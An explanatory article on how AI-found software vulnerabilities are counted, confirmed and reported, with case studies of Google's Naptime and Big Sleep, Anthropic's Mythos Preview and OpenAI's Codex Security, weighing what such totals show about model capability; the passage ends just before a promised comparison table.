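# Counting vulnerabilities that AI finds in real software, as evidence of what AI can do

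## How a suspected flaw becomes a confirmed vulnerability

AI systems built on large language models now search widely used software for security flaws, and the companies that build them publish running totals of the flaws found. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence, that Google's Big Sleep agent was reporting previously unknown flaws in real code as early as 2024. By April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was announcing thousands of them. Developers offer these totals as evidence of how capable their models are, but the strength of that evidence depends on what is counted. A total may count a model's unchecked suspicions, flaws that a hired expert has confirmed, or flaws that the people responsible for the software have accepted and repaired. For the same search, these counts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

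### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its authors did not intend. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break a security promise the software makes, for instance that one user cannot read another's files. The difference often lies outside the faulty line, as in this fragment of C:

```c
void set_label(const char *text) {
    char label[16];
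    strcpy(label, text);     /* copies everything, however long */
    show(label);
}

set_label(config_name);      /* typed in by the administrator */
set_label(packet_name);      /* sent by anyone on the network */
```

The function sets aside 16 bytes and copies in text of any length, so long text overflows into neighbouring memory. If the program contains only the first call, the only person who can cause the overflow already controls the machine and gains nothing from it. The second call lets strangers cause it too, and they can at least crash the program and may be able to run their own code. A tool that flags the `strcpy` line has found a bug in either case, but it has found a vulnerability only if the program contains the second call.

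A bug in real code can become a vulnerability years after it was written. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. The underlying bug dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when a programmer restructured the code around it.

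Confirming a vulnerability also requires deciding what the software is meant to protect against. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the documentation for the core of the Linux operating system, contains a long list of exclusions. For example, a crash is not considered a vulnerability if only the root user, who has full control of the system, can cause it, or if causing it requires mounting a corrupted disk image. The kernel's developers still want to hear about such problems and fix them as ordinary bugs. Another project could aim to protect against more and count the same crash as a vulnerability.

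### What a language model adds to older methods

Before language models, people found flaws in roughly three ways. Experts read code. Static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it, flagged patterns that resemble known mistakes. Fuzzers fed a program millions of random or mutated inputs and watched for crashes. Because many memory errors cause no immediate crash, testers usually combine fuzzing with a detector such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Fuzzers and static analysers produce large numbers of candidates, but many are false positives, so, as Lbath and colleagues point out, human experts still had to do the triage, proof and repair.

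The counting problem is older than AI. *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that Google's fuzzing service for open-source software found over 1,000 bugs in its first five months, of which 264 were potential vulnerabilities. Counting crashes is even less precise, because many different inputs can trigger the same bug. A fuzzer that produces more crashes than its rival may have found fewer bugs, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned. Tools try to merge repeats by comparing the chain of function calls in progress at the moment of the crash. This assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs, and *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) reported no known direct test of that assumption. Such shortcuts mostly inflate the count, but they can also merge two distinct bugs into one and hide a vulnerability, as *FirmReBugger* (2026) illustrates.

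In the procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe, the team puts a program and its source code in an isolated container and asks a language model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and adds debugging code if it needs to. It ends with either a bug report and a proof of concept (an input or procedure that triggers the flaw) or a statement that it found nothing. Before this search begins, the harness (the software around the model) has the model rank files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to hold interesting bugs. It then gives each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies do not all find the same flaw. Before a human looks at the reports, a final copy judges whether each one is real and worth attention.

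A model can also report possible flaws that never crash a program, such as a login check that an attacker can skip. AddressSanitizer can't help confirm these. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are so easy to verify, and very high accuracy on memory errors may not carry over to logic flaws.

### From candidate to public record

CERT/CC mediates between people who find flaws and the organisations that must fix them. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a process that runs from discovery through reporting, validation, prioritisation and remediation to public awareness and deployment. The large AI programmes add their own checks before they report a flaw.

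A suspected flaw starts as a candidate, which the AI system identifies on its own. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts as candidates every distinct crash and every vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. Candidates accumulate quickly. While Anthropic researchers were validating and submitting their first flaw in the Firefox browser, the model found fifty more crashing inputs.

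The next step is reproduction, in which a person or a script reruns the proof of concept on a clean copy of the software. One researcher reproduced the first Firefox flaw in a separate virtual machine with the latest release, and two colleagues then validated it too. A real flaw may be dropped at this step if it depends on rare timing and doesn't reappear. A crash that occurs only with debugging features switched on will reappear every time and pass, although the Linux developers would not call it a vulnerability.

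Triage checks whether a suspected flaw is real, new and serious. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises analysts to accept a report as credible once the flaw has been confirmed by the vendor or by an analyst who is neither vendor nor reporter. Without such confirmation, analysts presume the report is credible and weigh signs for and against it, because wasting some work is better than rejecting a real flaw. This presumption is sensible for protecting users but lenient for measuring a finder's skill. Raw fuzzer output does not qualify as a vulnerability report, nor does a bug without discernible security impact. In Anthropic's programme, outside security firms do most of the triage, and Anthropic calls their review the rate-limiting step. Confirmed totals leave out candidates that nobody has reviewed, even if they are real vulnerabilities.

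Finders usually report flaws under coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainer (the person or team responsible for the software) in private and publish only after a fix or a deadline. The deadline is commonly 90 days. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors that long and withholds the details for 30 days after any fix that arrives in time. For reports from January 1, 2027 onward, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Until the deadline passes, outsiders can check very little. Flaws counted as "reported" may also not have been reviewed before they were sent, since some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged Anthropic to submit everything in bulk.

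The maintainer then assesses the report. The flaw may not exist. It may be a real bug with no security consequences, one that somebody else has already reported, or a real vulnerability in code that the maintainer does not intend to repair. The maintainer may also never answer. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel's guide for reporters, wrote that most bugs reported through the security team were regular bugs that reporters had misclassified. He added that when a bug is found with AI help, several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. A patch to the same guide on AI-assisted reports, *Documentation*, says that long lists of invented theoretical consequences make triage harder. Maintainers can also be wrong, and an overworked one may dismiss a real flaw. But they know what the software is meant to guarantee, and the CVE Program's *CVE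 Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) direct the organisations that issue public identifiers to generally accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists.

A fix is stronger evidence, because a maintainer has spent time on it. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than its reviewers' confirmations, though a lagging one. Patch counts can still be misleading, because maintainers also patch ordinary bugs, one patch can close several findings, and a patch that lands after a report may have been prompted by someone else's report. Patches can also be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

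The last step is a public record, usually an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (a CVE record) or a GitHub Security Advisory. A single flaw may have both, and some maintainers release a fix without publishing either.

### Three ratios and an invented example

Three ratios describe a search of this kind:

True positive rate = findings judged real ÷ findings reviewed

Recall = vulnerabilities found ÷ all vulnerabilities present

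Duplicate rate = findings already known or already reported ÷ findings judged real

The true positive rate, which statisticians call precision, is hard to interpret without knowing who judged the findings and what they counted as real. Anthropic's published rate is based on the outside firms' verdicts, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix as true positives. "Duplicate" can mean that the system found the same bug twice or that an outsider had already found it. The duplicate rate as defined here covers only the second case. Recall usually can't be measured, because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in a real program.

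Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sets an AI system loose on 40 open-source projects and collects 1,000 candidates.

| Stage | Left | What dropped out | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | | The AI system |
| Reproduced | 700 | 300 that did not trigger again | An automatic rerun |
| Distinct | 400 | 300 repeats of the same flaws | The developer's engineers |
| Reviewed | 250 | 150 still in the queue | The reviewers' available time |
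| Judged real and reported | 225 | 25 caused by the test set-up | A hired security firm |
| Accepted as new vulnerabilities | 80 | 60 ordinary bugs, 40 known vulnerabilities, 15 not flaws at all, 30 unanswered | Maintainers |
| Fixed | 55 | 25 awaiting a fix | Maintainers |
| Fixed and serious | 36 | 19 of low or medium severity | Maintainers |

The developer could truthfully announce 1,000 candidates, 225 expert-confirmed findings, 80 new vulnerabilities that maintainers accepted, or 36 serious ones already fixed. If maintainers published CVE records for 40 of the fixes, the developer could announce that number instead.

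The rates vary just as much, although nobody has lied or made a serious mistake. The firm's true positive rate is 225 out of 250 (90%). Maintainers answered 195 reports and found a real bug of some kind behind 180 of them (92%), but only 80 of the 195 (41%) were new vulnerabilities. The duplicate rate is 40 out of 180 (22%).

The true figure is probably higher than 36. The 150 findings in the queue would yield another 48 new vulnerabilities if they resembled the 250 already reviewed, though they may yield fewer because reviewers tend to take the most serious-looking cases first. The unanswered reports and pending fixes would add more. The table can't be used to work out recall, the share of all vulnerabilities in the projects that were found. Maintainers confirmed 120 vulnerabilities, including those already known. That is a recall of 20% if the 40 projects contain 600 vulnerabilities in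 all, and 1% if they contain 12,000.

### From a count to a capability

Developers who cite such totals argue that the system found N vulnerabilities and therefore has capability C. This inference holds only if five conditions are met.

1. The flaws are real, in the judgement of somebody competent other than the system.
2. They are new. A model that reports a flaw from a public bug tracker may only have remembered it.
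3. They matter, which means that an attacker can reach the faulty code in software as people use it and gain something by doing so.
4. The system did the work. If engineers chose the target, pointed to the suspicious function and threw out nine bad reports for every good one, part of the credit is theirs.
5. The effort is known: how many projects, runs and dollars went into the search, including those that produced nothing.

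How much each condition matters depends on the capability being claimed. If the claim is only that the system can find a serious flaw that experts had missed, one well-documented case is enough, and the cost hardly matters. If the claim is that the system does so reliably or cheaply, even a thousand cases can't establish it without a record of the failures. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. A low count of confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't show that the capability is absent, since slow reviewers and unresponsive maintainers reduce the count whatever the model can do.

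Developers also use benchmarks made of programs with known flaws, which are easier to grade because the examiner has the answers and can calculate recall. But a known flaw has usually left a fix and a description on the internet, and the model may have seen both in training. A flaw that nobody had discovered cannot have leaked this way. This is the main reason Carlini and colleagues give for turning to real software, along with the fact that their model had nearly exhausted the benchmarks. Real projects also come at full size, with the irrelevant code that curated exercises leave out, and the findings are judged by a maintainer who had no part in designing the test and has to maintain the patched code. Lbath and colleagues argue that a good score on planted or reproduced flaws doesn't show what the same system has achieved outside the test or how much human help it needed there. However,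 real software has no complete list of flaws, so nobody can measure how many a system missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems on the share of delivered results that hold up, and record recall separately where a source reports it.

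## Single discoveries as evidence: Google's Naptime and Big Sleep

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero published benchmark scores for a system called Naptime. By early October, its successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. Google published a detailed account of the flaw, so it is a good case for asking how much a single discovery can prove.

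### Naptime and its benchmark scores

Project Zero had been working since mid-2023 on using a language model to do parts of its job. The project was jokingly named Naptime, after the naps its researchers hoped to take while the model worked. Glazunov and Brand thought that existing tests understated the models' abilities. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, released earlier in 2024, includes small artificial C++ programs with memory errors, and its designers had concluded that no model did very well on them. But in that test, the model was given a whole source file and had to reply with a single string, an input that would crash the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right.

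Glazunov and Brand proposed five principles for a fairer test. The model should have room to reason at length, be able to interact with the program, and have the specialised tools that a human researcher uses. The tasks should have answers that a machine can verify with certainty. The model should also explore different hypotheses in separate attempts, because exploring several in one attempt had proved very inefficient.

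Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser shows the source code of any function or variable and lists the places that refer to it. A Python sandbox does exact arithmetic and builds complicated inputs. A debugger runs the program on those inputs, pauses it at chosen points and shows the values in memory. A reporter lets the model give up or declare success, and if it declares success, the system automatically checks that the program crashed.

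The researchers reported scores up to 20 times higher than Meta's. That figure compares GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests, with one answer per challenge, to its perfect 1.00 in Naptime, with ten attempts. The table compares scores from the same number of attempts.

| Test and model | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
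|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption (corrected), GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption (corrected), Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On buffer overflows, Naptime has a large advantage over the plain prompt however many attempts the model gets. Even the plain prompt's score of 0.20 overstates how well it did, because all of its successes earned only half credit, for an input of roughly the right length. On memory corruption, Naptime's tools made little difference to a single attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with them. The tools helped over many attempts, as scores with Naptime kept improving after those with the plain prompt had stopped.

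The memory corruption scores needed correcting because many of the test programs had an easier way to crash than their designers intended. A helper function halted the program whenever it received an unexpected character, so a model could pass the challenge by entering one. The automatic check looked only for a crash, so it counted these as successes. When Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on buffer overflows over 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 when the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

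In 2024 these scores were good evidence that the earlier test had understated the models' ability, but weak evidence of how well they could do security research. Glazunov and Brand themselves called the skill involved "rather basic". The benchmark programs always contain a bug that the model can reach through ordinary input, whereas in a large real program, much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control.

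### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. The team chose SQLite for the tool's first extensive trial on real software. A competitor in a US government AI contest had recently found a less serious bug in SQLite.

The agent's task was variant analysis, which means starting from a flaw that has already been fixed and looking for similar mistakes that the fix missed. Attackers do this by hand because it takes little effort and often works. Google Project Zero considered it a better fit for the models of the time than an open-ended search, since the model starts with a concrete theory that another bug like the known one probably exists. The team chose SQLite as the target, collected its recent changes, and removed the trivial and documentation-only ones by hand. It then gave the agent a change's description and edited lines, and asked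 it to look through the current code for related problems.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro. It started from a large change to the way SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, which are tables that a piece of code computes on demand. The run went roughly as follows:

1. The agent read the change and guessed that any remaining mistake would lie in two functions that process these conditions.
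2. After exploring the code, it adapted the test that came with the change and ran it. The test failed because it relied on an extension missing from the team's copy of SQLite.
3. The agent searched the source for virtual tables that were available and picked `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers.
4. It wrote a query that sent a condition on this table through the suspect code. The program crashed, but in `seriesBestIndex`, a function that belongs to `generate_series` and that the agent had not been investigating.
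5. From the crash it worked out the cause and wrote a short query that triggers the flaw, by asking `generate_series` for the row whose ROWID (SQLite's internal row number) is 1.

SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 as a special value for the ROWID. The faulty function forgot about the special value. In simplified form:

```c
int slots[7];

position = column - 1;                     /* ROWID is column -1, so this gives -2 */
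assert(position >= 0 && position <= 2);    /* checked in debug builds only */
slots[position] = i;                       /* writes before the start of the array */
```

This is a stack buffer underflow, in which the program writes to memory just before an array that holds a function's temporary data. The agent was working with a debug build, where the assertion catches the bad value and stops the program, and its quoted report explains this failed assertion. The researchers' own tests showed that in a release build, which lacks the assertion, the write goes ahead and corrupts a pointer that the program follows moments later. The team judged this likely to be exploitable. Reading "the agent found an exploitable vulnerability" to mean that the agent established that it was exploitable would therefore credit the agent with some of the researchers' work.

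The code change the agent started from was only loosely related to the flaw, and the agent's theory was vague until the crash. The team remarked that this often happens in human variant analysis, because understanding one bug leads a researcher to others. The agent also benefited from knowing SQLite well. It often used `generate_series` without looking it up, and the researchers joked that it seemed to know more about the software than they did. The same method might do worse on code that rarely appears in a model's training data.

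SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report in early October, before any official release contained it, so users of official releases were never exposed. The flaw was too new for the model to have memorised it. But finding it is weaker evidence of the model's ability than finding a flaw that had survived years of expert scrutiny, as Anthropic's model later did in OpenBSD.

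Google called the find the first public example of an AI agent discovering an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The qualifiers matter because other AI tools had already found other types of vulnerabilities, as Google acknowledged, according to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

Fuzzers had been testing SQLite for years, so the team asked why none had produced such a simple query. This was largely because of how the fuzzers were configured. The setup that Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs against SQLite leaves out `generate_series`, and another setup contained an older version of the function without the bug. A suitable setup existed, but few people seemed to use it.

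The team then tried to find the flaw again with AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same command-line program that the agent had received. They checked that the sample inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on a single processor core, AFL had not found the flaw. Adding the necessary keywords to its dictionary did not solve the problem. AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only when a sample input was already very close to the crashing query. It favours inputs that reach new parts of the code, which was a poor guide to this flaw.

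The experiment supports the claim that the flaw was not trivial, but not a general claim that Big Sleep was better than fuzzing. AFL is badly suited to SQL because most random changes to a query break its grammar, and the program then rejects the query. The team said so, and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. Even in July 2026, with far stronger models in use, the Chrome security team wrote in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) that fuzzing remained especially good at finding bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the browser's code.

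### CVE-2025-6965 and what "found" means

On July 15, 2025, Google announced a second SQLite case. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that Google had used threat intelligence and Big Sleep together to identify a critical flaw known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

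The flaw is well established. SQLite's developers fixed it in version 3.50.2, released on June 28, 2025. According to their description, which Openwall (2025) reproduced on its security mailing list, an attacker who can insert arbitrary SQL commands into an application might make SQLite read past the end of an array. Google later explained in an advisory that the problem arises in aggregate queries, such as those that compute totals, when they refer to more than 32,767 distinct columns. SQLite truncated column indexes above that number, which is the largest a signed 16-bit integer can hold. Ratings of the flaw's seriousness vary. On CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) gives it 9.8 (critical) under version 3 and 7.2 (high) under version 4. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) assigns it medium priority.

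Big Sleep's part in the discovery is much less clear. In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said that Google's threat intelligence group had noticed signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not immediately tell which one. The spokesperson said the group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. The public CVE record, which CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) reproduces, lists a human finder, Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

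At least three parties could claim to have found this flaw. The attackers knew about it first, if Google read the signs correctly. Google's analysts discovered that an unknown flaw existed. Big Sleep, directed by Google staff, located it in the source code. Someone counting AI discoveries from Google's announcement would include this case, but someone relying on the finder named in the CVE record might credit Stolyarov.

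How impressive the last step was depends on the indicators, which Google has kept secret. If they included a fragment of the attackers' query with its tens of thousands of columns, a competent programmer could probably have traced the flaw without AI. If they revealed only that the attack involved SQLite, Big Sleep had to search the whole engine, though the evidence that a flaw existed was a great advantage. Joyce wrote that a human in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find the vulnerability. That suggests, but doesn't establish, that the search was narrower, perhaps confined to the differences between the versions.

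Outsiders can't check the story about the attackers either. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, by Eduard Kovacs, reported that Google refused to provide technical details and that it was unclear how the company knew the flaw was at risk of exploitation. Kovacs found no public reports of attackers exploiting any SQLite flaw, and no SQLite flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, though that catalogue is known to be incomplete. Google may have good reason for secrecy, since explaining how it watches attackers would help them hide. Even so, the case is stronger evidence that Big Sleep was useful to defenders than that it could discover flaws unaided, because finding a flaw before attackers use it is valuable even with a strong hint.

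### From single finds to a public tracker

Google also began listing Big Sleep's disclosed findings on a public issue tracker. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* described the first batch, which Google published in August 2025. The vulnerabilities were in open-source projects, including a multimedia framework, a set of printer filters, an embeddable JavaScript engine and the Redis database. Google gave all 20 a second-level priority for fixing, though their potential impact ranged from low to high.

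A human expert reviews the agent's findings before Google reports them, according to a statement that spokesperson Kimberly Samra gave to TechCrunch, which appears in Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*. Samra added that the agent had found and reproduced each vulnerability without human intervention. Even if the agent works alone on each flaw, the public list also depends on which findings the experts decide to send. Samra did not say how many they reject, so the tracker can't be used to work out how often the agent is right.

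Lbath and colleagues counted 87 reports on the tracker on October 31, 2026, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them (94%). This high rate makes it unlikely that many of the reports were worthless. But Lbath and colleagues give almost the same rate, 93%, for Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021, before language models were used for such work. The similarity suggests that careful selection and reporting may explain much of the rate, whether people or AI find the flaws.

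The number of reports is a poor guide to how much Big Sleep finds. The tracker grew from 20 entries to 87 in about 15 months, or between four and five a month, but Google also uses the system on its own code. The Chrome security team credited it with finding bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. By mid-2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google agent that writes security fixes, were running every 24 hours on all changes to Chrome's code. Google reported that this process kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the finished product in May 2026 alone, nearly a quarter of the tracker's total. Flaws caught this early never reach users, and outsiders have no maintainer's verdict or public advisory to check them against.

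Google also finds vulnerabilities with AI systems other than Big Sleep. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a separate harness around Google's Gemini model, and that harness found a 13-year-old flaw that could have let an attacker read a user's local files. Anyone who uses discoveries to track one system's progress has to count the two systems' discoveries separately.

### How far one case can go

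The 2024 SQLite case is enough to refute the claim that language models could only repeat known flaws or solve artificial exercises, even if a fuzzer could have found the same flaw. Unlike a total, the published steps also show how the agent found the flaw, including what the researchers prepared, where the agent's first theory was wrong and how it used the crash to correct that theory. Anyone with the old source code can run the query and reproduce the crash. However, the team selected these steps from a successful run and left others out, so they are a better guide to how the agent succeeds than to how it usually behaves.

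A single discovery doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. An agent that finds a flaw in 10% of its runs needs about 30 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success, while one that finds a flaw in 0.1% of its runs needs about 3,000. Each could then yield one equally convincing discovery, although the first agent is a hundred times as reliable as the second. Google did not publish how many code changes Big Sleep examined or how many runs found nothing.

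For the same reason, nobody outside Google can calculate what it cost to find the SQLite flaw. The account gives 150 CPU-hours for the fuzzer's unsuccessful search, but no figure for the agent's computing bill or for the time researchers spent preparing the trial and studying the result. Big Sleep may have found the flaw for less money than a well-configured fuzzer would have, or for far more.

The result does not show that the agent rivals human experts, because the team did not compare the two, for example by giving experienced researchers the same code changes and the same number of hours. It shows the minimum that Gemini 1.5 Pro could do in the autumn of 2024 with good tools and familiar software. Claims about later models need separate evidence.

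## The totals that AI developers announced in 2025 and 2026

Big Sleep's first public list had 20 entries, few enough for an outsider to read in a few minutes. Over the following year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google announced far larger totals. OpenAI's total rose from ten flaws in October 2025 to more than 500,000 in June 2026, partly because many more customers were using its tool and partly because the company had changed what it counted.

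### The first claims, October 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI's Aardvark, an agent built on GPT-5, read each change to a codebase, tried to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment and proposed a fix. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reported "numerous" vulnerabilities in open-source projects, ten of which had received CVE identifiers. OpenAI reported recall only for a set of test repositories, where Aardvark found 92% of the known and artificially added flaws.

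On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced a total fifty times as large. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. The testers gave it Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions, and either an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher validated each flaw. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the search was for memory corruption. This probably made validating 500 flaws manageable, since a crash is easy to check. The validation established that the flaws existed, but Axios did not report who had rated them all as high-severity.

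Anthropic described three of the flaws, in the document processor Ghostscript, the smart-card utility OpenSC and the GIF library CGIF. After fuzzing and manual analysis found nothing in Ghostscript, Opus 4.6 searched the record of past code changes for clues. The model chose this starting point itself, whereas Google's researchers had chosen a similar one for Big Sleep in 2024.

A month later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) restated the total as more than 500 "zero-day vulnerabilities", meaning flaws unknown to the maintainers, and left out their severity. It also reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The Firefox total is much smaller, but its severity ratings came from the organisation that has to fix the flaws.

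Also in March, OpenAI renamed Aardvark and began counting differently. OpenAI's *Codex Security* reported that in 30 days the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) in its test customers' repositories and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. The tool assigned these ratings itself, and OpenAI did not say how many of the findings customers had confirmed. OpenAI cited the low rate of critical findings, which appeared in under 0.1% of commits, as a sign that the tool creates little noise. But a low rate shows only that the tool is selective, and it would be the same if every alarm were false. OpenAI also said that false positive rates had fallen by more than half during testing, but it did not give the starting rate, so they could have fallen from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%.

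Meanwhile, the number of CVE identifiers had risen only from 10 to 14. Thirteen of the 16 identifiers that OpenAI listed as examples carry 2025 numbers, so the new total probably includes many of Aardvark's 10, and adding the two totals would count those flaws twice.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Its launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that the model had found "thousands" of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but offered it through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The participants were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered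 the participants usage credits worth as much as $100 million, donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, and promised a public report within 90 days.

The figure of "thousands" was a projection from 198 reports that human reviewers had checked. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if those results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. They acknowledged that they could not be certain of the ratings. The sample may also have been unrepresentative, because the team sent reviewers the findings that looked most severe.

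Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic described only a few in detail. For some others it published cryptographic hashes, short strings that are computed from a file but reveal nothing about its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the file in April. A hash doesn't show that the file describes a real flaw, and Carlini and colleagues noted that the file could even be empty. They published 15 hashes in support of a claim of thousands of flaws, and some of the hashes were for a report and a proof of concept of the same flaw.

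Anthropic published the promised report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on May 22. It wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Later in the report, and again in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) in June, Anthropic attributed that total to the partners alone, so the figure seems to leave out its own search of open-source software. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not say who had rated the severity of the partners' flaws or how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed.

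Anthropic gave much more detail about its own search, which covered over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. That is 62%, or 69% after leaving out the findings that reviewers judged invalid. Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings less often than in April, when agreement was 89%, although the April sample may have included more findings of lower severity. Anthropic allowed for the lower rate by projecting nearly 3,900 serious flaws from this search rather than 6,202.

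### Later claims by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

On May 12, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Microsoft said MDASH had helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication, four of them critical, and had found all 21 flaws planted in a private test with no false positives. In its notes on that month's security updates, Microsoft (2026) said its own staff had discovered a larger share of the fixed issues than in earlier months, many of them with AI. The count of 16 is small, but Microsoft maintains Windows, so the maintainer has already judged these vulnerabilities to be real.

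On June 22, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported the largest numbers so far. Since March, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI gave no severities for these and called them findings, a looser term than vulnerabilities. In the Aardvark announcement, OpenAI had estimated that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs of any kind. At that rate, about 360,000 of the 30 million commits would have introduced a bug, well below the 500,000 findings classified as fixed. One commit can introduce several bugs, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they make it unlikely that most of the 500,000 were serious vulnerabilities.

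OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), announced the same day, uses a stricter procedure. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits search open-source projects with OpenAI's models and check every security issue before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI reported "hundreds" of issues across 19 projects and dozens of merged patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) listed 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 public issue reports, 19 of which maintainers had closed with a fix. Some of the pull requests improved a project's testing and did not repair a particular flaw, but the public tally also omits part of the work because several projects take security reports only in private.

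OpenAI also reported that, in its wider research, its models had flagged hundreds of possible issues in the Linux kernel and automatically produced 24 exploits that let an ordinary user take over the machine. Its researchers had confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, another operating system, and had reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than ten in Safari. OpenAI withheld most of the details until the disclosure process had finished.

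Google's largest total was the 1,072 security bugs it fixed in versions 149 and 150 of Chrome, as SecurityWeek reported in July. That was more than it had fixed in the previous 23 versions combined, and Google attributed the increase to its Gemini-based harness. Google considered all of these bugs worth fixing, but people found some of them without AI. Also in July, ThaiCERT's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reported that a specialised Google model had produced 55 confirmed findings in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

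### Which totals can be compared

The table sorts the main totals by what the developers counted.

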